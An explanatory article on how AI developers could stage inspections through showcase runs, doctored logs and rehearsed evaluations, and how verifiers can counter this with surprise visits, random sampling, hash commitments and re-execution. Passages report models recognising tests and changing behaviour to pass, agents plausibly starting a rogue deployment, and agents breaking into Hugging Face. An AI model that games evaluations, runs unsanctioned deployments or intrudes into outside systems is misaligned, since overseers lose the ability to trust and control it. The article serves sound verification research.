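# Decoy Training Runs and Staged Compliance: How AI Inspectors Could Be Deceived and How They Can Check

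## What inspectors are shown and how it can be staged

AI verification means checking from outside that a company or state is developing AI as it promised. The promise may be part of a treaty, a law or a voluntary pledge. For example, a company or state might promise not to train any model above a certain size, or not to release one until it passes agreed safety tests. The company or state under inspection is the host (technical papers often say "prover"), and the party that wants proof and sends the inspectors is the verifier. Inspection of AI training under a treaty is still only a proposal. As of late 2026, outside evaluators study the models and safety work of a few large AI companies under voluntary arrangements. Outsiders have been testing models before release for several years, but the pilots that place evaluators inside a company began only in 2026.

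An inspector depends on the host for nearly everything she sees, because the host runs the building, writes the software, keeps the records and employs the people who answer her questions. A host that has broken its promise can therefore stage the visit, arranging it to look compliant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, argues that states may refuse to limit their AI work unless they can check on one another, because a state that holds back alone could fall behind. If a host only pretends to hold back while its rivals really do, it gains the advantage they give up. The case for guarding against staging rests on this incentive rather than on a proven instance of a staged AI inspection.

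### Runs, checkpoints, logs and evaluations

An AI model is a file of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, plus the code that computes with them. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. The software feeds a batch of data through the model, measures how far the output was from the target, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next batch. Developers usually train first on enormous amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the better attempts. Each recorded attempt is called a rollout. The runs that matter for international rules occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) and its chip use in chip-hours (one chip busy for one hour).

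During a run, the software regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, mainly so that engineers can restart from the last copy after a crash. Checkpoints are also the only way for an outsider to find out what the model was like halfway through. The software also writes logs, which list the time, the error, the batch of data, the number of chips at work and any failures at each step. Nothing in a log file itself ties it to the chips, and anyone who can write the file can rewrite it. Code, data, settings, logs and checkpoints together make up the training transcript, the full record of the run.

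A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its release. Evaluators put questions or scenarios to the model and analyse the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some test the model's capabilities, for example in hacking or biology, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying, or examine the company's own safety procedures. OpenAI has pointed out that the harness, the surrounding software that gives a model its tools, memory and ways of recovering from mistakes, can change performance in key respects. The same model can therefore look weak in one harness and strong in another.

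An inspector in a data centre sees racks of machines that look the same whatever they compute, plus graphs on a screen, files, and a terminal on which a model answers questions. Based on these, she must sign a statement saying roughly that the host trained this model with this code, this data, and this much computing, that the model passed these tests, and that the host is running nothing else that the rules forbid. Files and demonstrations can support the claims about the model but not the last claim, because no file can show that other work is absent.

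### Three forms of staging

The host can stage a showcase run, a real and compliant training run meant to draw inspectors' attention away from another one. The chips are busy, the logs are accurate, and the final model is the one the logs describe. The run misleads inspectors into believing that it is the only one, or the only large one.

Doctored records exploit a different belief, that the record describes what happened. The run the inspector asks about did break the rules, and the host has changed the record of it, perhaps by leaving out a dataset, understating the length of the run, or removing the results of a test that went badly. This is the cruder deception because a false record can conflict with other evidence, such as a checkpoint that the stated data could not have produced, an electricity bill, or an engineer's memory.

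In a rehearsed evaluation, the host knows the tests in advance and prepares the model for them, or presents a different model or harness from the one it really uses. The inspector then believes that the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. Outsiders may find this form especially hard to judge, because a model can produce misleading results even when the host is honest. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. A company that has rehearsed the model can therefore blame a later discrepancy on the model.

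A host could combine these forms of staging, but the showcase run requires the least lying, because an inspector may confirm that every record she receives is true and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### What a verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues offer the clearest breakdown of the task. They restrict themselves to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips in use for several months, and divide verification into four subgoals:

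1. The declared uses of computing are accurate: the models and their outputs came about as the host claims.
2. The declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as a score below an agreed limit on a test of dangerous capability.
3. The known AI data centres hold no other large use: the verifier can account for what their chips were doing.
4. No hidden data centres exist, and no large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for a violation.

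"Declared" means self-reported. The checks on accuracy and on properties both start from the host's own list, so however well the verifier performs them, they test only whether its entries are true. The verifier needs the checks for other uses and for hidden sites to test whether the list is complete.

A declaration can be accurate but incomplete. Suppose, as an invented example, that a host has one known data centre with 20,000 chips and declares a single training run, which used 8,000 of them for 30 days. The inspectors recompute parts of the full transcript and the numbers match, so the declaration is accurate. They test the resulting model and it stays below the agreed limit. The declared run used 5.76 million chip-hours, but the data centre could have supplied 14.4 million over the same 30 days, and the inspectors have not checked how the remaining 8.64 million were used. Those chips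 may have been idle or answering customers' questions, as the host may claim, but they could also have carried out a second training run 1.5 times as large as the declared one. If the second run took place in a building that the host never declared, even a perfect account of the known data centre would miss it.

A verifier can catch doctored records at the accuracy check if it can test them against something the host did not write. Rehearsed evaluations are meant to mislead the verifier at the check on properties, but they can also involve a lie about accuracy, as when the host substitutes another model and falsely claims that the run produced it.

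Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence to meet the four subgoals: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They chose layers that are largely independent, so that a host would have to defeat several at once. Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, they could outline a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Many of the devices have not yet been built or tested against a determined opponent. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their effect is less certain. Baker and colleagues also distinguish compliance from safety, because even if a verifier proves that a model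 stayed under a limit, the limit may have been the wrong one.

### Outside evaluators before the autumn of 2026

The closest thing to an AI inspection so far is third-party evaluation, in which a company invites an outside organisation to test its models. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests on early checkpoints before deployment since GPT-4. Evaluators have had little time. NPR found that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model but gave it four. Under AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, at least 20 are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

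Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) against testing only the last checkpoint before release. Serious risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many depend on the company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model, and a finished model may be aware that it is being tested. In a separate post, Apollo Research proposed "training-run assessments", which come closer to inspecting the run itself. An outsider would look at intermediate checkpoints, rollouts, the tasks and reward signals used in reinforcement learning, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

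The nonprofit METR tried to assess whole companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not one that would withstand serious efforts to stop it.

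METR disclosed that any company could leave its pilot silently before approving the use of its information. This is a serious gap where staging is concerned, because a company that feared a discovery could have withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part. Participants could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. In some cases, METR left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its findings, and the companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an advance on earlier arrangements. But it also wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

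Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, made a more thorough visit to OpenAI to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site and eventually six. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. OpenAI had already admitted the incident. A verifier who suspects a host of hiding something would have just as many records to search and less help finding the relevant ones.

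### The September pledges

In September the heads of several AI companies publicly called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. Anthropic pledged such a scheme, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". By the end of the month six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

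Evaluators moved quickly to say what the promise should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, lists five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control, no significant other business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them make their disagreements public.
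- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to a time-limited redaction process for specified interests such as security and intellectual property.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding should survive such conclusions.
- Access should equal that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff, with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' data.

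Anthropic's first partner shows how hard the condition on independence is to meet. In mid-September Anthropic announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff would have employee-like access. Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other firms, and NPR noted that neither company had addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. There are few alternatives, because the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and people with the necessary skill have often worked with the AI companies or know people who do.

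Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of September, proposed a more specific design in which the developer states its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This gives both sides a definite question and shows the reader what the evaluators settled. But the assessment starts from the developer's claims, as a treaty inspection starts from the host's declarations, so if it went no further it would miss a run about which the developer had claimed nothing. Apollo presented its principles as a minimal starting point and warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions.

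### Who chooses what the assessors see

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for studying model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models). OpenAI said it would provide "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord.

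The terms differ a good deal from one assessor to the next.

| Assessor | Task | Who decides what it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | Access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods; OpenAI picks the employees, and Apollo may suggest names |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date; a study of its monitoring is also planned | The agreement fixes the run and the access; within them METR sets its own priorities |
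| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal tests of model alignment for six weeks from early December | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and rules on any request for more access |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by analysing model internals, chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers | Goodfire promises "deep access", with few published details |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces "scoped rules of access" and a right to explain those limits in public. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Apollo will publish two reports, which can include what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or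 Apollo establishes it independently.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with selected evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI reads the report before publication and can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results on internal-only models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

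The choice of run matters most in METR's assessment, which covers the reinforcement learning run that OpenAI described as its largest. When the parties trust each other, this is a sensible way to direct scarce attention to where problems are most likely. A treaty verifier would first have to check that no larger run existed, because a developer could present a showcase run as its largest.

### The dispute over employee-level access

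Both sides largely agree on the terms but disagree about whether the terms honour Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that employees tell outsiders what they have failed to ask about.

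In his commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and finds it plausible that OpenAI has met its commitments under the White House Accord. He still concludes that the programme falls short of the 12 September pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. Transluce likewise calls its own access "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

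Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replies that the company is opening some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for testing key safety claims. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. She added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that they can use an existing process to obtain statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally.

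A well-chosen set of checkpoints and records may be enough to check a stated claim about a given model, and an assessor gains little from reading office chat for that purpose. To find out what the company has left out, however, she needs sources the company did not select, and on this point the critics have the better argument. The pilots also fall short of the Forum's conditions, because assessors have less access than privileged employees and a ban on publishing anything about internal-only models goes well beyond a time-limited redaction.

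None of these pilots was designed to catch a host that is trying to deceive inspectors. Apollo is asking whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers, METR is searching for misbehaviour by the model in a training run, and Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception by models. In each case the AI system is the suspected deceiver, and the company is a partner that supplies the evidence. Of the four subgoals, the work mostly addresses the properties of declared models and, to a lesser extent, whether the account of a run is accurate. The announced tasks do not include counting OpenAI's chip-hours or searching for runs and sites that OpenAI has not mentioned. A treaty verifier could still directly borrow the public list of requests that the company refused, because a host that stages a visit must keep some things out of sight, and inspectors could use a pattern of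 refusals to decide where to press.

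## Choosing what to inspect so the host cannot prepare it

A host can stage only what it expects inspectors to look at. To prepare, it needs to know roughly when they will come, which buildings, machines and records they will ask for, and whom they will want to meet. OpenAI's pilots settle much of this beforehand. A verifier who suspects the host has to keep it from predicting these details, and she can do so for each one separately. For example, she might announce a visit a month ahead but wait until she arrives to choose which racks to inspect, which days' records to request and, by lot, whom to interview.

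### Notice

Advance notice gives a host time to change what inspectors will see. A few hours might be enough to stop a run and switch the chips to permitted work, and a few weeks might be enough to write a consistent set of false records. Drug regulators face the same problem, since a drug company also runs the building and writes the records that inspectors check.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines for American patients, and more than half of those factories are overseas. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the FDA has historically announced most foreign inspections in advance. GAO had earlier told Congress that the notice could be as long as 12 weeks, which might let manufacturers fix problems before the visit, while domestic factories almost never got a warning. A factory that fixes a real fault before a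 visit has at least fixed it, but an AI host could pause a forbidden training run for the inspectors and resume it as soon as they left.

A journalist's account in Newsweek (2019) describes Indian drug plants staging their inspections. Altaf Lal, who took over the FDA's India office in 2013, persuaded the agency to try short-notice and unannounced visits there. An extract from Katherine Eban's book on the generic drug industry, quoted on the blog Chemjobber (2019), describes one of the first of these visits, in January 2014. The inspectors had planned to arrive unannounced at a plant in northern India on a Monday. They feared the plant had found out, so they came on the Sunday and went straight to the quality control laboratory.

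Travel arrangements can warn a host that inspectors are coming. Until the Indian experiment, the FDA involved factories in getting visas and booking hotels. GAO reported in 2022 that the agency had since stopped. Treaty inspectors would find the problem harder to avoid, because the state that issues their visas may be the host. Standing visas, or inspectors who already live in the country, would remove that warning.

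It is harder to establish whether surprise visits find more. From January 2014 to August 2015 the FDA cut the notice for inspections in India to one business day or less. It then dropped the initiative, partly because it lacked an adequate protocol or criteria for evaluating an experiment in a single country and still had to analyse the data.

The FDA's next attempt, a pilot that began in March 2022, is designed to compare about 250 unannounced inspections with 250 announced ones across India and China. Unannounced inspections come with 72 hours' notice or less, sometimes under an hour, and announced ones with at least eight weeks'. The FDA records what the inspectors observe, how much time and money each visit takes, and what the inspectors think. By May 2024 it had begun 110 unannounced inspections and 32 announced ones, and officials expected the final evaluation to take several years.

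Without waiting for the result, the FDA announced in May 2025 that it would expand unannounced foreign inspections. Miller and Zeta, two senior FDA officials, report in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that the unannounced share of the India office's inspections rose from 47% in fiscal year 2025 to 87% in the part of fiscal 2026 they cover. In China it rose from 19% to 61%. They call unannounced visits a more effective way to assess true manufacturing quality, but their figures don't include the faults found.

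Other evidence on advance notice is indirect. Researchers at Indiana University and Ohio State University matched generic drugs to the plants that made them and found 54% more severe adverse events for drugs made in India than for equivalent American ones. SciTechDaily links the gap to prearranged inspections, but the two countries' industries differ in many other ways. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that a study of FDA inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by the economist Emily Cuddy, associated longer gaps since the last inspection with poorer compliance. That is a reason to inspect often, with or without warning. The case for surprise inspections therefore still rests on reported incidents and the reasoning that hosts can prepare when warned, though the pilot may yet measure the effect.

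Surprise inspections also have drawbacks. The FDA sends two investigators on pilot inspections for safety, whereas most used to travel alone. Two visits failed in the first phase in India. In one case the company had gone out of business, and in the other the factory, whose products were already on an import alert, said it was not ready. Both times, the FDA sent the inspectors to another factory the next day.

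### Picking at random

A large data centre holds tens of thousands of chips, and a training run leaves more records than anyone could read, so the verifier has to sample. Suppose that a share f of the items on a list is false and the inspector picks n of them at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a genuine item, so all n picks miss the false ones with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

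1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the items on a list are false, 300 random picks catch at least one about 95% of the time. If 5% are false, 59 picks are enough. In general, a 95% chance of catching a false item takes roughly 3/f picks, where f is the fraction of items that are false. The length of the list hardly matters, so if 5% of the chips are false, checking 59 is enough for a cluster of 20,000 or 200,000.

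Small violations are hard to catch by sampling. If 0.1% of records are false, the inspector needs to check about 3,000 to be likely to find one, and a single doctored record among a million would almost certainly escape. The verifier therefore has to decide beforehand how large a violation she is willing to risk missing. Repeated sampling helps, because a host that keeps breaking the rules has to escape detection every time. A monthly sample with a 50% chance of catching the violation would catch it within six months 98% of the time.

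Regulators often prefer to inspect where they expect trouble. For fiscal 2020, the FDA listed about 4,200 drug factories and had the staff for 1,500 routine inspections. It reserved 450 for factories that were due under its own rules, such as those it had not visited for five years, and gave the other 1,050 to the factories with the highest risk scores. This uses scarce inspectors sensibly, but a low-risk factory that had just been inspected could guess that it would not be inspected again for a while. Likewise, a verifier who always inspected the largest AI cluster would show the host where not to put a forbidden run. She can send most of her inspectors where a violation would matter most and still keep some visits for sites drawn by lot.

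### Sampling chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied this reasoning to AI training (Chinchilla is a language model). In his design, firmware, the low-level software built into a device, freezes each chip at random moments, copies the part of the model's weights then in memory, and saves a fingerprint of the copy. Inspectors later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the fingerprints, and look for signs of tampering. The host must supply a training transcript that accounts for each fingerprint.

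The calculation starts from the share of the host's chips that would carry evidence of a forbidden run:

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−r × M))

Here H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP that one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips the host owns. The first factor is the smallest share of its chips that could have done the work. The second is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot since the last round of inspections, given r snapshots a day and M days between rounds. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a round every 30 days, it comes to 95%. Shavit then solves the sampling rule for s, the number of chips to pick in each round for a detection probability p:

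s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) × M / T

A host that spread a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP over a year would need at least 4,030 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If it owned 100,000, about 4% of them would have taken part and 3.8% would hold evidence, so sampling 60 chips over the year would catch the run 90% of the time. Shavit gives results for other run sizes, also for a 90% chance of detection, including those of two older language models, GPT-3 and PaLM.

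| Training run | FLOP | H100 chips needed for one year | Picks a year if the host owns 100,000 chips | Picks a year if it owns 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easy to catch because they need many chips. A patient host gains little by using fewer chips for longer, since each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. Several hosts could hide a run better by each contributing a few chips, so Shavit proposes treating them all as one host. He estimated that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

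These numbers depend on strong assumptions: nobody can switch off the chips' firmware, the verifier knows who owns every chip, and inspectors notice physical tampering. The guarantee also covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit looks like one from a permitted run. Shavit suggests setting the threshold at half the real limit to compensate.

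### When random picks fail

The sampling rule holds only if the host cannot predict or influence the picks. The host should therefore hand over commitments that lock in its records before anyone draws the sample. Neither side should control the draw. For example, each side could seal a secret number, then both could open them together and use the sum to choose what to inspect. A joint draw also reassures the host that the verifier is not steering the picks towards the host's secrets.

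Refusals can also undermine the draw. If the host can say that a rack is down for repairs and offer the one beside it, the host is choosing which rack gets inspected. Shavit treats a refusal to comply as itself an indication of guilt, as financial auditors do. A more lenient rule would accept a documented fault but keep the rack sealed until an inspector could examine it.

The list has to be complete, too. GAO found in 2008 that the FDA did not know how many foreign factories it was supposed to inspect. Some factories on its list had closed or did not make drugs for the American market, while some that did make them had never registered. In fiscal 2017 and 2018, about 40% of the inspections assigned to the FDA's China office were for factories that did not need one. Phone calls to newly registered factories helped bring that share below 10% by 2019. But the calls could not reach unregistered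 factories, and in 2022 FDA officials still believed there were a substantial number of these.

AI inspectors would have the same trouble with undeclared chips. Even Shavit's design lets the host exempt some known chips from monitoring, because firmware cannot easily tell a training run from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. He accepts these exemptions until someone solves that problem, so his guarantee covers only the chips that the host lets the verifier monitor.

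Finally, the inspector has to recognise a false item when she picks one. If 1% of items are false and she recognises them only half the time, 300 picks give her a 78% chance of catching at least one instead of 95%, and she would need about 600 picks to get back to 95%. If she can never recognise a skilful forgery, more picks will not help. Pharma Manufacturing's *10 companies hit by FDA's 2025 inspection crackdown* describes a congressional analysis of FDA records from 2014 to 2024, in which some investigators found problems at nearly every factory they visited while others rarely cited any, even in countries with a history of quality failures. A host that knew which inspector was coming could better estimate its chances of being caught, so the verifier should draw the inspectors by lot as well.

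### Which days to examine

Inspectors who spend three days in a data centre see three days of work, while the run they are looking for may have lasted months. They need to examine a past period that the host could not have predicted they would choose. Shavit's method makes this possible by having chips take snapshots of the weights in their memory. The snapshots must happen at random times, because a host that knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each one.

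In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write that data centre inspections could probably detect forbidden training only if the chips keep some form of activity log. Without logs, inspectors could still judge the size of a site and check its hardware.

A later proposal, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, also uses random sampling, but samples network traffic instead of relying on the chip. It is a working draft, and its design would need testing before anyone relied on it. It assumes that rival states will not trust each other's chips or firmware. Devices on the network cables record the traffic between the servers and give the verifier a commitment to each piece, while the host keeps the full records. The verifier later picks intervals at random, and the host has to bring the matching records to a secure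 room for checking. If the verifier waits until June to choose an afternoon in March, the host cannot have known which afternoon to prepare, and it cannot change the records afterwards without contradicting the commitments she already holds.

This has two advantages over sampling chips. The equipment can go into existing data centres, so verification need not wait for a new generation of chips. It would also apply to both training and the use of finished models, which matters for rules that cover more than the size of a training run. However, the host has to store the records for as long as the verifier may ask for them, and the devices have to monitor all the relevant traffic.

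The end of a visit needs as much care as the beginning, because a host that knows the inspectors' return flight can answer slowly until they have to leave. FDA inspectors based in the United States make three-week trips that may cover three countries, and they told GAO that they had little room to extend one inspection without cutting into the next. FDA staff who live in India or China generally schedule one inspection at a time and can stay longer if they find something.

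### Staying on site or arriving by surprise

A verifier could avoid giving the host notice by monitoring the site continuously. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes this for only part of the work. Cameras, sensors or guards would constantly watch the perimeter, the cabling of the recording devices and everyone who enters the building, while inspectors would examine components and seals in occasional random inspections. This division makes sense because someone could move a cable and put it back within minutes, which only constant watching would catch, whereas a damaged seal would still be damaged when an inspector arrived.

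Inspectors who stay for a long time get to know the staff they inspect, and the host learns their habits. Lal's reforms in India responded to compromised investigators as well as to fraud by companies, according to the book extract in Chemjobber. Resident inspectors are also hard to recruit. In June 2024, four of the FDA's seven investigator posts in India and seven of its nine in China were vacant. Officials said that staff worried, among other things, about arbitrary enforcement of China's national security laws. Permanently installed equipment and unannounced inspections look like the better combination for AI, at least between states that distrust each other.

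Hosts have good reasons to object to either. An inspector free to move around a data centre could steal model weights, training methods or customers' data, and the host cannot easily tell whether an awkward question is an attempt at espionage. Wasil and colleagues expect some states to see on-site inspections as intrusive and to raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty.

The proposed compromises limit what inspectors can touch or take away but let them choose what to inspect. Shavit would let a host remove the storage from a server and send the chosen chip to a neutral site, so inspectors don't have to enter the building. Because the host has the chip to itself between selection and examination, this works only if inspectors can detect tampering, perhaps with the help of special packaging. In the working draft, confidential records stay in the building, and the verifier receives only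 commitments and an answer in a format both sides have agreed on. The host may also require inspection teams of people with diverse backgrounds, who monitor one another.

The chips in a large run work in step, so freezing one for a snapshot can hold up the rest. Shavit would take snapshots only as often as the sampling calculation requires. The working draft aims to keep costs below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

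Hosts can use safety rules as a pretext for delay. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) names the need for escorts in restricted economic zones as one reason the FDA used to avoid surprise visits abroad. An escort is reasonable in a data centre because of the electrical equipment, as long as the inspector chooses the route and the escort learns the destination only on the way.

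Host governments may want their own officials present. Indian officials once accused FDA investigators of inspecting factories without the Indian observers called for in an agreement between the two countries. The FDA denied it and said it was still working out how to include them, according to FDAnews' *India Not Getting Advance Notice of Inspections, Officials Charge*. A verifier could allow observers but tell them where to go only when the inspectors set out. States may accept such terms more readily when they apply in both directions. Shavit points out that Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

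## Checking that the records match the run

Suppose the draw picks an afternoon in March. The host hands over its records for that afternoon, and the inspector has to check whether they match what the chips did.

### What a log can prove

A log file alone cannot establish that the run it describes took place, because someone could have forged it. An inspector can check the file for contradictions, such as a step that ended before the previous one began, and a hasty forgery may well contain some. If she finds none, the file may be genuine or carefully forged.

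The outside researchers who reviewed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident relied on material from OpenAI itself. A treaty inspector who got the same files from a host she distrusted could compare them with one another, but she would probably never know if someone had edited them all consistently beforehand.

Commitments prevent this kind of late editing. The host runs each record through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string, and sends the verifier only the string. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. When the host later produces the record, the verifier hashes it herself. If the strings match, the file existed when she received the commitment and nobody has changed it since.

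A long run leaves millions of records, and the host will not want to reveal them all to prove that one of them is in the set. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) suggest a hash tree in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The host hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs until a single string remains, which it sends to the verifier. To prove later that one record belongs to a set of a million, the host needs to show only that record and about 20 hashes.

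A commitment prevents a host from changing a record later, but it does not make the record true, since the host can write a false log and then commit to it. Shavit's remedy is to have the host commit to its settings and training data at the start of the run, before it can know which weights the run will produce or when a chip will take a snapshot of them. To lie, the host would then have to commit to false data that happened to lead to weights it had not yet seen.

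### Re-running part of the run

To test whether a committed record is true, the verifier repeats some of the computation. Each training step depends only on the weights before it, the next batch of data and the settings, so anyone who has these can do the step again. The check goes as follows:

1. Before the run, the host sends commitments to its code, settings, random seed and training data.
2. During the run, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and sends a commitment to each one. The stretch between two checkpoints is a segment.
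3. Later, the verifier picks segments by a draw that the host cannot predict.
4. For each segment, the host brings the two checkpoints and the data to a computer that both sides accept. The verifier hashes the files and compares the results with the commitments.
5. The computer loads the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded data for the recorded number of steps, and arrives at its own version of the second checkpoint.
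6. The verifier compares the two versions. If they are close enough, the segment passes.

The host fails the fourth step if a file is missing or does not match its commitment. The result of the sixth step is a matter of degree, because two honest repetitions rarely give identical weights. Chips round off every sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the software on AI chips often changes the order to run faster.

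Choi and colleagues use a reproducibility test that allows for this noise:

error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / [(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖) / 2]

W₀ is the first checkpoint, W₁ is the second checkpoint as the host reported it, and Ŵ is the verifier's own version of the second. The double bars stand for distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The segment counts as reproducible if the error stays below a tolerance ε with probability above 1 − δ.

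Suppose the reported weights and the verifier's weights both end 10 units from the first checkpoint and 0.1 units from each other. The error is 0.1 / 10 = 0.01. If the host had trained on other data and the two versions ended 4 units apart, the error would be 0.4. Dividing by the distance from the first checkpoint matters because weights can move much farther early in a run than near its end, so a fixed distance threshold would be too strict for some segments and too lax for others.

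A narrower tolerance catches more false segments but also fails more honest ones. If an honest segment had one chance in a thousand of failing, a verifier who checked 300 honest segments would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

The check also needs a place to run. Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The host first gives the verifier only hashes, then supplies the real data and weights inside the cluster, and the only information let out is whether the tests succeeded. The cluster must be able to reproduce the host's computation, which could be hard if the host uses rare or proprietary chips. Choi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the verifier's computation. The host re-runs a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints closer together, and the verifier picks among these shorter pieces. They repeat this until the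 remaining work is small enough for the verifier to do herself. Choi and colleagues mention this as a direction for research and did not test it.

### What 300 segments cost

Suppose a training run kept 16,000 chips running continuously for 100 days and saved a checkpoint every 14.4 minutes. It used 38.4 million chip-hours, divided into 10,000 segments of 3,840 chip-hours each. Re-executing 300 segments would take 1.15 million chip-hours, or 3% of the run. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need 48 days if it worked as efficiently as the original cluster.

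By the sampling formula, those 300 picks would very probably catch a host that had falsified 1% of the segments. If only one segment in the whole run is false, the chance of catching it drops to 3%.

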